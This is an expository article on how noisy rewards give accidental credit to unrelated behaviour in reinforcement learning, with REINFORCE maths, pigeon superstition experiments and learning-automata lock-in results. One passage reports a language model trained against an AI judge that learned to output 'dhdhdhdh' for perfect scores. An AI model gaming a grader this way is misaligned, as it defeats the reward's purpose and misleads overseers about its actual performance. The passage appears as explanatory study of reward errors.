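# Accidental credit in reinforcement learning: when noisy rewards strengthen behaviour that did not earn them

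## How a learning update credits behaviour that did not earn the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores how things went. In each situation, the program takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next situation. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters. The return is the total reward collected after an action or over a whole attempt, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

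Rewards often come late. A chess program receives the result of a game only after the last move, though an early move may have decided it. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a reward. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, a master's thesis by Schubert (2022), traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Minsky. Most algorithms handle it crudely, by reinforcing the actions that came before the reward and relying on repetition to sort out which of them mattered.

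Until there has been enough repetition, some of the reinforcement goes to behaviour that occurred alongside the reward without helping to cause it. This is accidental credit. A stable behaviour that exists because of accidental credit is a superstitious habit. The name goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1948 saw something like superstition in pigeons that he fed at regular intervals regardless of what they did.

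### The update

The simplest algorithm that shows the mechanism is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for networks of randomly firing units. After each attempt it changes the parameters θ as follows:

change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size, a small positive number, and R is the return. The baseline b is a reference level for the return, typically the average of recent returns. The difference R − b is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the return was than the baseline. The last factor is the gradient of the log-probability that the policy π gave to action a in situation s, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for the same product, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor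 × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility".

An update makes whatever the policy did more likely if the outcome beats the baseline and less likely if it falls short. Only the action taken gets a direct signal. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the probabilities of the other actions change only because all the probabilities must add up to one.

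When an attempt consists of many actions, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the steps, and the same advantage multiplies every term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes a robot that takes ten actions before reaching a goal. A good final outcome raises the probability of all ten, useful or not. Williams found the whole-episode version especially slow, which did not surprise him because it spreads credit or blame "uniformly over all past times".

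A learning update can also penalise good behaviour by mistake. In a grid-world example from *Hindsight-DICE* (2023), an agent walks through three squares of fire, picks up a diamond and then reaches the exit, where it receives a large negative reward because of the fire. A typical policy gradient method (the family that includes REINFORCE) makes all of these steps less likely, including picking up the diamond, which was the best action on that square. Many methods also discount, giving less credit or blame to actions further from the outcome. Discounting makes the problem worse here because the diamond is nearer the exit than the fire is, so picking it up is penalised more than walking through the fire.

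Some misplaced credit is easy to remove. An action cannot cause a reward that came before it, so the algorithm can drop the terms that credit actions with earlier rewards. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of its Spinning Up course, explains that these terms have a mean of zero but a variance above zero, so they only add noise. Rewards that come after an action are harder to handle, because only some of them depend on it. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as a problem of separating causation from correlation, since common methods raise the probability of any action that preceded a reward, regardless of its effect on that reward. The paper adds that this still leads to the best policy in the limit, but may take a long time.

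The problem is acute in language models because a single rollout (one complete sampled attempt, such as a full response to a prompt) can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and training applies one score for the final answer to all of them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this is "sucking supervision through a straw". If a model tries a maths problem a hundred times and three attempts reach the right answer, training makes every token of those three attempts more likely, including the tokens in any wrong turns.

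### What exactly becomes stronger

A common and useful approximation is that reward strengthens whatever internal computation produced the behaviour. If a model writes a needless preamble before solving a problem, the update strengthens the preamble along with the solution.

Williams's simplest unit shows why. It outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p depends on a weighted sum of its inputs. For this unit the update changes the weight on each input by

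α × (R − b) × (y − p) × x

where y is the output that the unit happened to produce and x is the value of that input. Say the inputs are all 0 or 1. A weight whose input was 0 does not change at all, so the update does fall on the connections that were active at the time. But it moves all of them in the same direction. An active input that was pulling against the action has its opposition weakened, even though it did nothing to produce the behaviour. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, originally claimed that reward in policy gradient methods reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as untrue in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. For the present purpose the weaker statement is enough, since a mannerism is a kind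 of action too.

### A habit that reward has nothing to do with

In a simple example, a policy has one habit, such as opening its answers with a stock phrase. It shows the habit with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a function that turns any number θ into a probability, so θ = 0 gives p = 0.5. The reward is response-independent, meaning that it does not depend on what the policy does, and the advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

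This is Williams's unit with a single input fixed at 1, so the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p when the habit occurs and −p when it does not. With a step size of 0.1, there are four possible updates.

| What happened | Change in θ | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit shown, advantage +1 | +0.1 × (1 − p) | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Habit shown, advantage −1 | −0.1 × (1 − p) | −0.05 | −0.01 |
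| Habit absent, advantage +1 | −0.1 × p | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Habit absent, advantage −1 | +0.1 × p | +0.05 | +0.09 |

In the third row, the policy leaves the habit out. That omission is also something the policy does, so a lucky reward strengthens it just as it would strengthen the habit.

To get the average update, weight the two gradients by how often they occur. With m for the average advantage, the sum is

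0.1 × m × [p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p)] = 0

This is zero for every p and every m, so it holds even if the baseline is wrong. The result is general because probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and the average gradient of the log-probability is therefore zero. OpenAI calls this the expected grad-log-prob lemma. Williams's first theorem gives the same result. With a constant step size, the average update equals the step size times the gradient of expected reward, and that gradient is zero if the habit has no effect on reward.

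Although the updates average zero, each one still moves θ. At p = 0.5 every move is 0.05 in size, equally likely to be up or down, and independent of the others. In a random walk like this, the typical distance from the start is the square root of the sum of the squared steps. Each squared step is 0.0025, so after 400 updates the sum is 1, and θ is typically about 1 away from where it started. (The true figure is slightly lower, because the steps shrink a little once p leaves 0.5.) A θ of +1 means p = 0.73 and a θ of −1 means p = 0.27, so the phrase that used to open half the answers now opens nearly three quarters of them, or about one quarter, even though the reward did not depend on it. This random movement under updates that average zero is called drift.

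How fast a policy drifts depends on the training set-up. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same displacement takes about 40,000 updates. Averaging each update over 100 rollouts also makes the typical step ten times smaller. If the reward is always 1 and the baseline is 0, θ wanders as it does in the coin-toss case, even though the reward carries no information. A baseline of 1 would stop this drift. But no baseline can predict a coin toss, and some noise remains in any task where luck affects the outcome.

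The walk slows down near the extremes. At p = 0.99, the habit appears in 99 rollouts out of 100, and each of those moves θ by only 0.001, while the remaining rollout moves it by 0.099. The root-mean-square step is about 0.01, a fifth of its size at p = 0.5. Because the updates are so small, a habit that has drifted close to certainty or extinction tends to stay there for a long time, even though nothing else holds it in place. In the worst case this becomes lock-in, where a policy gives one action such a high probability that it stops sampling the others and so stops learning about them.

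### When the habit has a price

The stock phrase is a neutral habit, one that leaves expected reward unchanged. A costly habit lowers it, perhaps because the phrase uses up space that the answer needed. For a costly habit the average update is no longer zero. Write d for the average return with the habit minus the average return without it. The average change in θ is then

α × p × (1 − p) × d

If the habit lowers the reward by a tenth of a unit, and luck still raises or lowers it by about one unit, then at p = 0.5 and step size 0.1 the average pull is −0.0025 per update. A single random step is twenty times as large. But the total pull grows in proportion to the number of updates, while drift grows only with the square root of that number, so the two are about equal after roughly 400 updates, and the pull exceeds the drift by a growing margin after that.

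On average, learning updates push against a habit that lowers reward, but the strength of that push is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy shows the habit. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If accidental credit makes the habit nearly universal, the correction becomes some 25 times weaker than it was at p = 0.5, because the policy so rarely tries acting without the habit. Habits that don't affect reward get no such correction. Since 2020, research on convergence has made progress on how long a habit that lowers reward can survive under these conditions.

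### Accidental credit, bad graders and spread

People conflate several problems under the term "noisy reward." Suppose a language model comes out of training with a habit of ending its answers with a rhetorical question.

Accidental credit may have caused the tic. In that case, the verdicts were unrelated to the endings, and the model drifted. Drift has no consistent direction, so retraining the model from the same starting point with different random draws is as likely to make the tic rarer as more common. A smaller step size or more rollouts per update weakens the drift.

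The grader may instead give higher scores to answers with rhetorical questions. This is a systematic reward error, a reward signal that reliably favours an unwanted behaviour. In the formula above, d is now positive as the grader measures it, so the average update strengthens the tic in every run, and more data strengthens it further. Karpathy described an extreme case in the same conversation with Patel. A model was being trained with another language model as judge, and its scores suddenly jumped to perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the judge gave full marks for no good reason. Because this error was not random, averaging over more attempts would only have taught the model the nonsense more thoroughly.

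An update can also spread a behaviour to situations where it was never rewarded, which is a separate issue from why the reward favoured it. Suppose that, in Williams's unit, one situation switches on inputs 1 and 2, and another switches on inputs 2 and 3. An update made in the first situation changes weights 1 and 2 by equal amounts. Because the second situation shares input 2, it gets half the effect, though nobody gave any reward there. Neural networks share parameters across situations on a vast scale, and much of their usefulness comes from this sharing. Turner gives the example of an animal that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear. The update may well teach it to run from large furry animals generally. Similarly, a rhetorical question that was rewarded in essays can spread to answers about tax law, whether the reward was due to chance, a biased grader or a sound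 judgement about essays.

Credit can also spread within one response. Suppose a single early choice, such as adopting a chatty register, leads both to clearer explanations and to the rhetorical question. A fair reward for clarity then makes the rhetorical question more likely too, although the question did nothing to earn it. This increase appears on average across training runs, whereas pure drift in a separate habit would average out. In a trained model the two can look identical, and telling them apart takes either repeated training runs or a reward known to be random.

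With a noisy reward, practically every update contains some accidental credit. The algebra does not show whether this credit leaves lasting habits in learners more complicated than one unit with one parameter, or whether the habits fade with further training. Skinner thought he had seen such habits persist in pigeons.

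## Pigeons fed regardless of what they did, 1948 to 2024

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described how eight pigeons behaved when food came on a timer. He kept each bird at 75 percent of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock brought a food hopper within reach at regular intervals, usually 15 seconds, and held it there for five. Nothing the bird did affected the food's delivery, so the reward was response-independent.

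Six of the eight birds developed a movement so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, making two or three turns between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, two more swung the head and body from side to side, and one made pecking or brushing motions at the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen the birds make any of these movements noticeably before the feedings began. The other two birds did nothing clear enough to count.

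Skinner explained the rituals by the closeness in time of movement and food. A bird happens to be doing something when the hopper appears, so it tends to do it again. If the next feeding comes soon enough, the bird is quite likely to be repeating the movement, so the food strengthens it further and makes another coincidence more probable. Some repetitions bring no food, and some food follows other behaviour, but on balance the movement gains strength.

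This loop is stronger than the drift that REINFORCE produces, in which many small pushes towards a common habit cancel a few large pushes away from it. In Skinner's account, a common movement weakens only when the bird repeats it without food, so a movement that becomes more common than the others should tend to remain so.

The account also implies that short intervals should work better than long ones. Skinner asked his readers to imagine a hundred photographs of a pigeon taken two seconds after the hopper withdrew. They would look much alike, with the bird still near the hopper. A hundred taken after ten seconds would show it in different parts of the cage, doing different things. A second feeding that comes quickly is therefore more likely to follow the same movement as the first, and a long wait leaves room for more unrewarded repetitions. Intervals of fifteen seconds worked very well,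 and intervals of a minute much less well. Once a bird had developed a ritual, though, Skinner could lengthen the interval, and one bird kept responding at a high rate with two minutes between feedings.

The paper's only long record is of another bird, which Skinner fed once a minute. The bird first moved its head sharply to the left. This movement grew more energetic until the whole body turned, and after many hours the bird was making a well-defined hop from its right foot to its left. Skinner put it on a drum-like sensor that recorded each hop, then stopped the feedings, a procedure called extinction. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it went 10 or 15 minutes with few hops or none. When the feedings resumed, it hopped again, weakly after the first feeding and more strongly after the second. Skinner extinguished the hop again and resumed the feedings. This time the bird began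 walking about the cage, and the hop did not return.

Ten thousand hops for no food shows a lot of persistence, but only in one bird. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in their review of work on free rewards, *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, that this bird's record is the only quantitative data Skinner presented.

### The same ritual in every bird

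Skinner took the variety of the rituals as a sign that nothing in the pigeon's nature had selected them. If coincidence decides which movement the food strengthens, different birds should end up with different movements, just as retraining a policy with different random draws should give it different accidental habits. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on how much the birds' rituals really differed.

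Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons two seconds of food at a time, either exactly every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Each bird had at least 72 daily sessions of 64 feedings. Simmelhag watched all of them and recorded 16 kinds of activity with push buttons, so the pair could see what each bird was doing in every second between feedings.

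Over the sessions the behaviour settled into a sequence with two parts. Early in the interval the birds performed what Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities, such as turning in quarter circles, flapping their wings or side-stepping along the wall. These varied a good deal between birds and rarely coincided with food. Later in the interval each bird switched to a terminal response, which it kept up until the food came. All four birds ended up with the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the food opening, though one held its head in the opening while on the irregular schedule and changed to pecking only after moving to the regular one. Some of Skinner's rituals look like interim activities, which Staddon and Simmelhag found more striking to watch than the terminal response, especially early in training.

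The way pecking began is the strongest evidence against Skinner's account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening. This was also their most common behaviour when food appeared, so it should have become their ritual if closeness in time were all that mattered. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session, so its pecking could not have grown out of coincidences with food.

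Accidental credit did not start the pecking, but it could help to keep it going, because a bird that pecks through the last seconds of every interval always receives food right after pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag compared free food with food that the birds had to earn by pecking a key, and the requirement changed the overall pattern very little.

Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation drew on Pavlov's experiments, in which a signal for food comes to produce part of the reaction to food itself. Here the signal was the passage of time, and pigeons peck at food, so they pecked as the time for food approached. Staddon and Simmelhag admitted that this could not cover every case, and they proposed a broader account in which one set of principles generates behaviour suited to the situation before any reward has had an effect, and reward then works by selectively eliminating some of that behaviour.

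In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas returned to Skinner's 15-second interval but used a much larger chamber to see where the birds chose to be. Nearly every experiment used four pigeons. An observer classified each bird's behaviour every three seconds, and pairs of observers agreed more than 90 percent of the time. After eating, the birds often circled away from the hopper, then returned to its wall and stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks, scratched at the wall and bumped it with their breasts until food came. Hardly any pecked the wall. The stepping, bobbing and other behaviour at the wall appeared within the first two sessions.

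Timberlake and Lucas then ran a series of tests in which Skinner's account and theirs gave different predictions.

| Test | If consequences shaped the behaviour | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|
| Free food every 15 seconds for 20 days | Each bird settles on its own movement | All four showed nearly the same wall-directed behaviour |
| Train two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then make the food free | The trained movement keeps coinciding with food and survives | Pecking and turning declined rapidly, and wall-directed behaviour replaced them |
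| Stop all food for 12 sessions, then resume | A new movement appears, as with Skinner's hopping bird | The same wall-directed behaviour returned |
| Give food when the bird stays by the hopper for 3 seconds | Wall-directed behaviour increases sharply | No consistent increase |
| Cancel the food if the bird goes near the hopper | Wall-directed behaviour fails to develop | All four birds developed it anyway; one kept it up and it declined in three |

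The last two rows go beyond accidental credit, because the birds' behaviour did affect the food. If a real connection between staying by the wall and being fed had so little effect, an occasional coincidence is unlikely to have had much. Consequences still had some influence. Birds that had earned food by turning moved about more afterwards than birds that had earned it by pecking, and cancelling meals reduced wall-directed behaviour in most cases. But the birds then circled or stood to one side instead, which other birds had already done under free feeding.

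Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding triggers parts of pigeons' normal food-searching behaviour. In their final experiment, they moved the hopper from the wall to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds now walked in circles around it with their heads towards the ground, as pigeons do when they search for scattered grain. The other two still spent much of their time at the wall, so the match with foraging in the wild is incomplete. Even so, moving the food changed the ritual in a way that suits a ground-feeding bird, which we would not expect from chance pairings of behaviour and food.

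Timberlake and Lucas also considered whether accidental rewards might shape movements the birds already made. They argued that the birds should then start out alike and grow apart, but their impression was that behaviour varied more at first and then converged. They had not measured this precisely and conceded that they could not rule out the idea with certainty. They also reported that every bird had a recognisable style: some scratched more, some swung the neck more, and some bobbed more intensely. Accidental credit could well have contributed to differences of that size.

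They suspected that Skinner had made most of his observations early, when behaviour may be most varied, and had counted any movement that increased as a separate ritual. Circling tends to come soon after eating and head-bobbing just before the next meal. An observer who records only the circling in one bird and only the bobbing in another will report two superstitions, even if both birds go through much the same sequence.

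Timberlake and Lucas had worked mainly with female pigeons of one strain, so their results might not have held for other birds. In *Superstition revisited*, Fernandez and Timberlake (2020) ran four experiments with food at fixed times, comparing male with female pigeons and then observing roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. Comparing the sexes helped explain the disagreements among earlier pigeon studies, and the animals did not develop idiosyncratic rituals in any of the experiments. The doves behaved much as pigeons do. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, the chickens did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, which is how their wild counterparts forage.

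Skinner partly recognised this, writing near the end of his paper that a clock set to 15 seconds in effect rewards a limited set of responses, the ones that pigeons frequently make 15 seconds after eating. Later work suggests that these responses account for most of the behaviour he saw. His observation that free food produces stereotyped behaviour has held up well, but his claim that coincidence selects the behaviour has not, except perhaps for the finer details that differ from bird to bird.

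### Habits that food once earned

A habit can also start because it earns food, then continue after the food no longer depends on it. This is closer to the situation in training, where a reward may depend on a behaviour for a while and then stop depending on it. On Skinner's account the habit should survive, because a bird that is already pecking steadily will usually be pecking when the free food arrives.

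The most favourable evidence comes from *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements* (Neuringer, 1970). Neuringer let inexperienced pigeons earn grain with their first three pecks at a response key, a small disc that registers pecks. For about 50 sessions after that, grain came on various schedules regardless of what the birds did, and they kept pecking the key throughout. He concluded that superstitions are common in pigeons. Gleeson and colleagues repeated the procedure in 1989 and again found that, after just three earned rewards, free food at irregular times maintained the pecking.

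Three coincidences seem very few to support fifty sessions of pecking, and pigeons also peck lit keys for reasons unrelated to earning food. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins found that lighting a key for a few seconds before each feeding makes hungry pigeons peck it, usually within a hundred pairings. A year later Williams and Williams arranged for each peck to turn off the light and cancel the meal, and the birds still pecked. Ingvarsson and Fernandez list Neuringer's experiment among several on persistence that included lights on the key or overhead but lacked the controls needed to tell whether accidental credit or the lights kept the birds pecking.

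In other experiments, pigeons trained to peck for food at set intervals were then given the food free at the same intervals. In many cases they pecked less, and often they almost stopped. One group tried intervals from 5 to 240 seconds and found reductions across the birds. Ingvarsson and Fernandez consider these reductions too general to be explained by each bird having picked up some other accidental habit. Timberlake and Lucas's trained birds fit the same pattern, but they had only three days of training. Timberlake and Lucas suggested that longer training, or a lit key to aim at, might have made the pecking last.

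The bare REINFORCE update does not predict this fading. A learner using it would keep the habit at roughly its trained level, apart from drift, once food no longer depended on pecking. Pigeons lose the habit faster, plausibly for two reasons. Pecking takes effort, so it is slightly worse than not pecking once it earns nothing. Regular free food also prompts other behaviour, such as stepping along the wall, that displaces the trained response. The observed declines do not show how much each contributes.

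Pigeons may keep responding after food becomes free because they cannot tell that it has. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) tested a similar idea with six pigeons. A blue key went dark, sometimes because the bird had pecked it and sometimes on its own. The bird then chose between two side keys, one correct if its peck had caused the event and the other correct if not. In some conditions the key only went dark, and in others three seconds of food or three seconds of darkness in the whole chamber followed. The birds chose most accurately when the key only went dark, less accurately when the whole chamber then went dark, and close to chance when food followed, even after extra training.

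So after being fed, a pigeon cannot easily tell whether it earned the food. Yet the birds showed no general tendency to report that they had earned it. When they favoured one answer, it was because they preferred the right-hand key, whichever answer it stood for. Gomes-Ng and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that superstitious behaviour comes from wrongly crediting one's own actions. They acknowledge, however, that the bird has to turn away and eat before it answers, and that eating may disrupt whatever it was doing to remember what had happened.

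Giving people attention, treats or breaks on a timer is a common treatment for problem behaviour such as self-injury. If Skinner was right, this risks rewarding the behaviour it is supposed to reduce. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report a meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues that found a large reduction in problem behaviour (an effect size of −1.58). Timed rewards do seem to maintain problem behaviour by accident, but rarely, and where therapists have seen this they could reverse it quickly by withholding the scheduled reward for a few seconds after the behaviour.

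### People pressing keys for random gems

The effect is also weak in human volunteers when the measure is a stable habit. In an experiment that Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe, Ono gave 20 undergraduates three levers and delivered rewards on a timer, and three of the students developed consistent superstitious behaviour. Rey and colleagues found that three of nine college students responded more for a while under free rewards, but the increase did not recur when the same students went through the condition again. Other experiments have relied on people's statements that they felt in control. Those are hard to compare with the pigeon experiments, since a person may be following a rule they have convinced themselves of.

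Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024), in *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, recorded both what people did and what they believed. They analysed data from 281 people who played an online game of 100 rounds. In each round, players typed any sequence on four keys and then learned whether they had won gems. The outcomes were random, with an average chance of winning of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent depending on the group. About half of the players also predicted their chances in every round and said every ten rounds how much control they felt they had.

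The more often people won, the more control they thought they had, until the feeling levelled off at a win rate of about 50 percent. After a run of optimistic predictions, players tended to feel more in control at the next report. That feeling in turn predicted more optimism over the following ten rounds, even after allowing for how optimistic the player had already been. Players who had to report along the way estimated their win rates more accurately and felt less in control than the others, which suggests that stopping to keep track weakens the illusion.

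People were also more likely to retype a sequence after a win than after a loss, a strategy known as win-stay, lose-shift, except in the 90 percent group, where the difference almost disappeared. Players with high win rates used fewer different sequences and expected less from a new sequence than from one they had already tried. Accidental credit seems to fit this pattern, since a chance win makes a sequence more attractive and someone who wins most of the time has little reason to try another. Repeating a sequence doesn't reduce the chance of winning, because every sequence is equally good. Lu and colleagues found evidence that random rewards narrow what people do, but they stopped after 100 rounds, so their result doesn't show whether the narrowing lasts.

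*Behavior and illusions* found that superstitious behaviour persisted among people exposed to it socially, but was temporary or declined in people working alone. The experiment began with a planted participant whose behaviour the others could observe, and newcomers later replaced earlier participants. The sessions were short, which may account for some of the decline.

### When a false association is worth having

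Acting on a false association is not always a mistake from the point of view of survival. Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, built a simple model of when natural selection favours treating one event as the cause of another, and expressed the condition as an inequality. The logic is easiest to see as a bet. Suppose that a rustle in the grass means a predator with probability p, that running away costs c, and that running away from a real predator gains b. Running pays on average whenever

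p × b > c

If being caught is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary sprint, an animal should run even if only one rustle in fifty comes from a predator. It will be wrong 49 times out of 50 and still do better than an animal that waits for proof.

By the same reasoning, it can make sense for a pigeon to perform an easy movement on the small chance that it brings food, but this does not show that pigeons reason or learn this way. Gomes-Ng and colleagues considered the related suggestion that evolution has given animals a standing bias towards seeing themselves as the cause. They found their results somewhat hard to reconcile with it, because their birds leaned towards "I did it" only when something else, such as a preference for one side, biased them that way.

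In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang and colleagues (2024) let mice move about freely and used light to switch on dopamine-releasing neurons whenever a mouse made a chosen spontaneous movement. Dopamine is a chemical that the brain releases after a reward and that reinforces the actions leading to it. Although only one kind of movement triggered the stimulation, the stimulation rapidly changed the structure of the animal's whole repertoire of behaviour. So credit affected more than the chosen movement, even with a perfectly reliable signal.

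It is hard to explain superstitious habits without considering the behaviours a learner already has. Hungry pigeons step and bob at the wall where food appears, chickens scratch the floor, and in both cases the food seems to bring out the behaviour more than create it. A ritual that appears in nearly every bird, as the stepping and bobbing did, is therefore poor evidence of accidental credit, however pointless it looks. A behaviour that differs between learners with the same history before the reward would be better evidence, but to find one an experimenter needs a record of what each learner did before any reward arrived. Staddon and Simmelhag made such a record by watching each pigeon for 3 to 15 sessions without food. The same precaution applies to language models trained on random rewards, since they have habits from earlier training.

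## Early learning rules and habits fixed by chance, 1950s to 2001

The effect of coincidence alone is easier to see in a mathematical learner, which has no instincts, than in a pigeon, which brings its own repertoire of behaviour to the cage. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller's 1955 book *Stochastic Models for Learning* treated learning as a series of changes in the probability of each response, and psychologists later used models of this family for simple choice experiments.

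One rule from that family, linear reward-inaction, isolates accidental credit especially well. The learner picks among several actions at random, each with its own probability. If the chosen action brings a reward, its probability p becomes

p + α × (1 − p)

where the step size α is a number between 0 and 1. The probabilities of the other actions all shrink by the same proportion to make room. If no reward comes, nothing changes. With α = 0.1, one reward moves an action from 0.5 to 0.55, and a second moves it to 0.595.

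Norman (1968) analysed rules of this type for choices between two responses in *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers*. Engineers independently arrived at the same rule through the theory of learning automata, which are simple devices that adjust their action probabilities according to feedback from an unknown environment. Narendra and Thathachar (1974) surveyed that work in *Learning Automata*.

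### Equal rewards still produce a habit

Say that actions A and B bring a reward equally often, and let p be the probability of A. The learner picks A with probability p, and a reward then raises p by α(1 − p). It picks B with probability 1 − p, and a reward then lowers p by αp. The average change, apart from a factor for how often rewards come, is

p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp = 0

So p is a fair game, as θ was for the stock phrase under REINFORCE, but p can stop changing for good. Once p reaches 1, the learner never picks B, so nothing can lower p again. Likewise, once p reaches 0, the learner never picks A and p stays there. These two values are the absorbing barriers in Norman's title.

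Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, proved that with a fixed step size p, the probability of choosing one of the two actions, always ends up at 0 or 1. (A two-armed bandit is a repeated choice between two uncertain options, named after a slot machine with two levers.) Every learner therefore finishes with a fixed habit, even though the rewards favour neither action. Because the game is fair, the chance of ending at 1 equals the starting value of p.

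How soon the learner settles on one choice depends mostly on the step size, α. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how undecided the learner is, and its average shrinks by a factor of 1 − rα² per trial, where r is the chance of a reward. If every choice brings a reward and α = 0.1, the factor is 0.99, so the average halves every 69 trials and is below one percent of its initial value after 500. With α = 0.01, this takes about a hundred times as long. Frequent rewards speed up the process because p changes only after a reward. This fits the narrower choices of the frequent winners in Lu and colleagues' gem game.

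With a large step, the habit can form on the first trial. Let α = 0.5, let both actions always bring a reward, and start at p = 0.5. If the learner picks A, p rises to 3/4, and picking A again takes it to 7/8 and then 15/16. The chance that it picks A on every trial for ever is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29

The same goes for B, so about 58 percent of these learners always repeat their first choice. The product stays above zero because the chance of trying the other action halves each time, so the chances of switching after the first choice (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on) add up to only one half.

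If ten actions start out equally common, each becomes the permanent habit in one run out of ten. Different learners then end up with different rituals, as Skinner believed his pigeons had. If one action starts at 70 percent, it becomes the habit in 70 percent of runs, so most learners share a habit that the reward did nothing to select. A learner's initial tendencies therefore strongly affect which habit it forms, even though this rule contains nothing about food or foraging.

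### How the better action can lose

If A brings a reward more often than B, p rises on average at every trial, and a learner that always moved by exactly the average would always settle on A. A real learner's moves depend on chance, and Williams compared its path to a biased random walk with a barrier at each end. The walk leans towards the barrier for A, but sometimes it hits the other one first and the learner settles on B.

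Many algorithms with random updates do escape from a bad resting point, because noise keeps shaking them off it. Lamberton and colleagues point out that this rule has no noise at p = 0 or p = 1, so the usual proofs of escape don't apply. They showed that with a fixed step size the worse action wins for good with a probability of at least

(1 − x)^(1/(α × r_B))

where x is the starting probability of the better action and r_B is the chance that the worse one brings a reward. With α = 0.5, even odds at the start and r_B = 0.5, this comes to 1/16. The bound does not depend on how good A is, so at least one learner in sixteen settles permanently on B even if A brings a reward every single time.

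Smaller learning steps make it rare to settle on the worse action. Norman (1971), in *Slow Learning with Small Drift in Two-Absorbing-Barrier Models*, showed that when learning is slow and the actions are nearly equal, a continuous random process approximates the path of p. By an approximation of this type, if A is rewarded 60 percent of the time and B 50 percent, and learning starts from even odds, the chance of ending with B is about 14 percent at α = 0.1, about 3 percent at α = 0.05 and less than one in a million at α = 0.01. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* credits Narendra and Thathachar with the general result that a small enough step makes the wrong outcome as unlikely as one wishes. Lamberton and colleagues thought that specialists knew this but had not proved it in full generality, and they supplied a proof for two actions. According to *On ergodic two-armed bandits* (2009), general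 convergence results came only thirty years after the rule itself.

A wrong habit under this rule reduces the expected reward on every later trial. Regret is the total reward that a learner forgoes compared with always choosing the best action. As *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* (2015) points out, any rule that can settle on the worse action has regret that grows in proportion to the number of trials. In the 14 percent case, one in seven learners loses an average of 0.1 rewards per trial indefinitely, so the average loss across all learners is 0.014 per trial.

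A learner can instead start with large steps and shrink them. Lamberton and colleagues showed that this works if the steps shrink fast enough. With a step of 1/(n + 1) on trial n, the learner is certain to settle on the better action, whatever the reward rates. If the steps shrink only as fast as 1/√n, some learners still settle on the worse one.

Shrinking steps do much less for neutral habits. When A and B are equally good and the steps shrink at the safe rate, p never reaches 0 or 1 but settles in between, at a value that depends on chance. Lamberton and colleagues connect this to Pólya's urn, in which one repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one black ball, the final share of red is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 percent. A learner with matching steps that starts at even odds and always receives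 a reward might end up choosing A 8 percent of the time or 93 percent, and it stays there because the steps have become too small to move it.

### One reward for a thousand choices

Reward-inaction is a special case of REINFORCE, with a baseline of 0 and a step size proportional to p(1 − p). Williams conjectured from simulations that other versions of REINFORCE behave similarly, usually reaching a policy better than those near it but with some chance, typically "comfortably small", of getting stuck at a worse one.

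The baseline has a large effect on that chance. Suppose that A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0.5. With a baseline of 0, picking either action makes it more likely, though A by twice as much, and Williams noted that such a learner may converge on B. With a baseline of 0.75, picking B gives a negative advantage, and every update moves the policy towards A. Williams saw the same problem in a unit that outputs a random number from a distribution with an adjustable centre and spread. Without a baseline, and with rewards that are never negative, the spread could shrink to nothing before the centre reached the best value.

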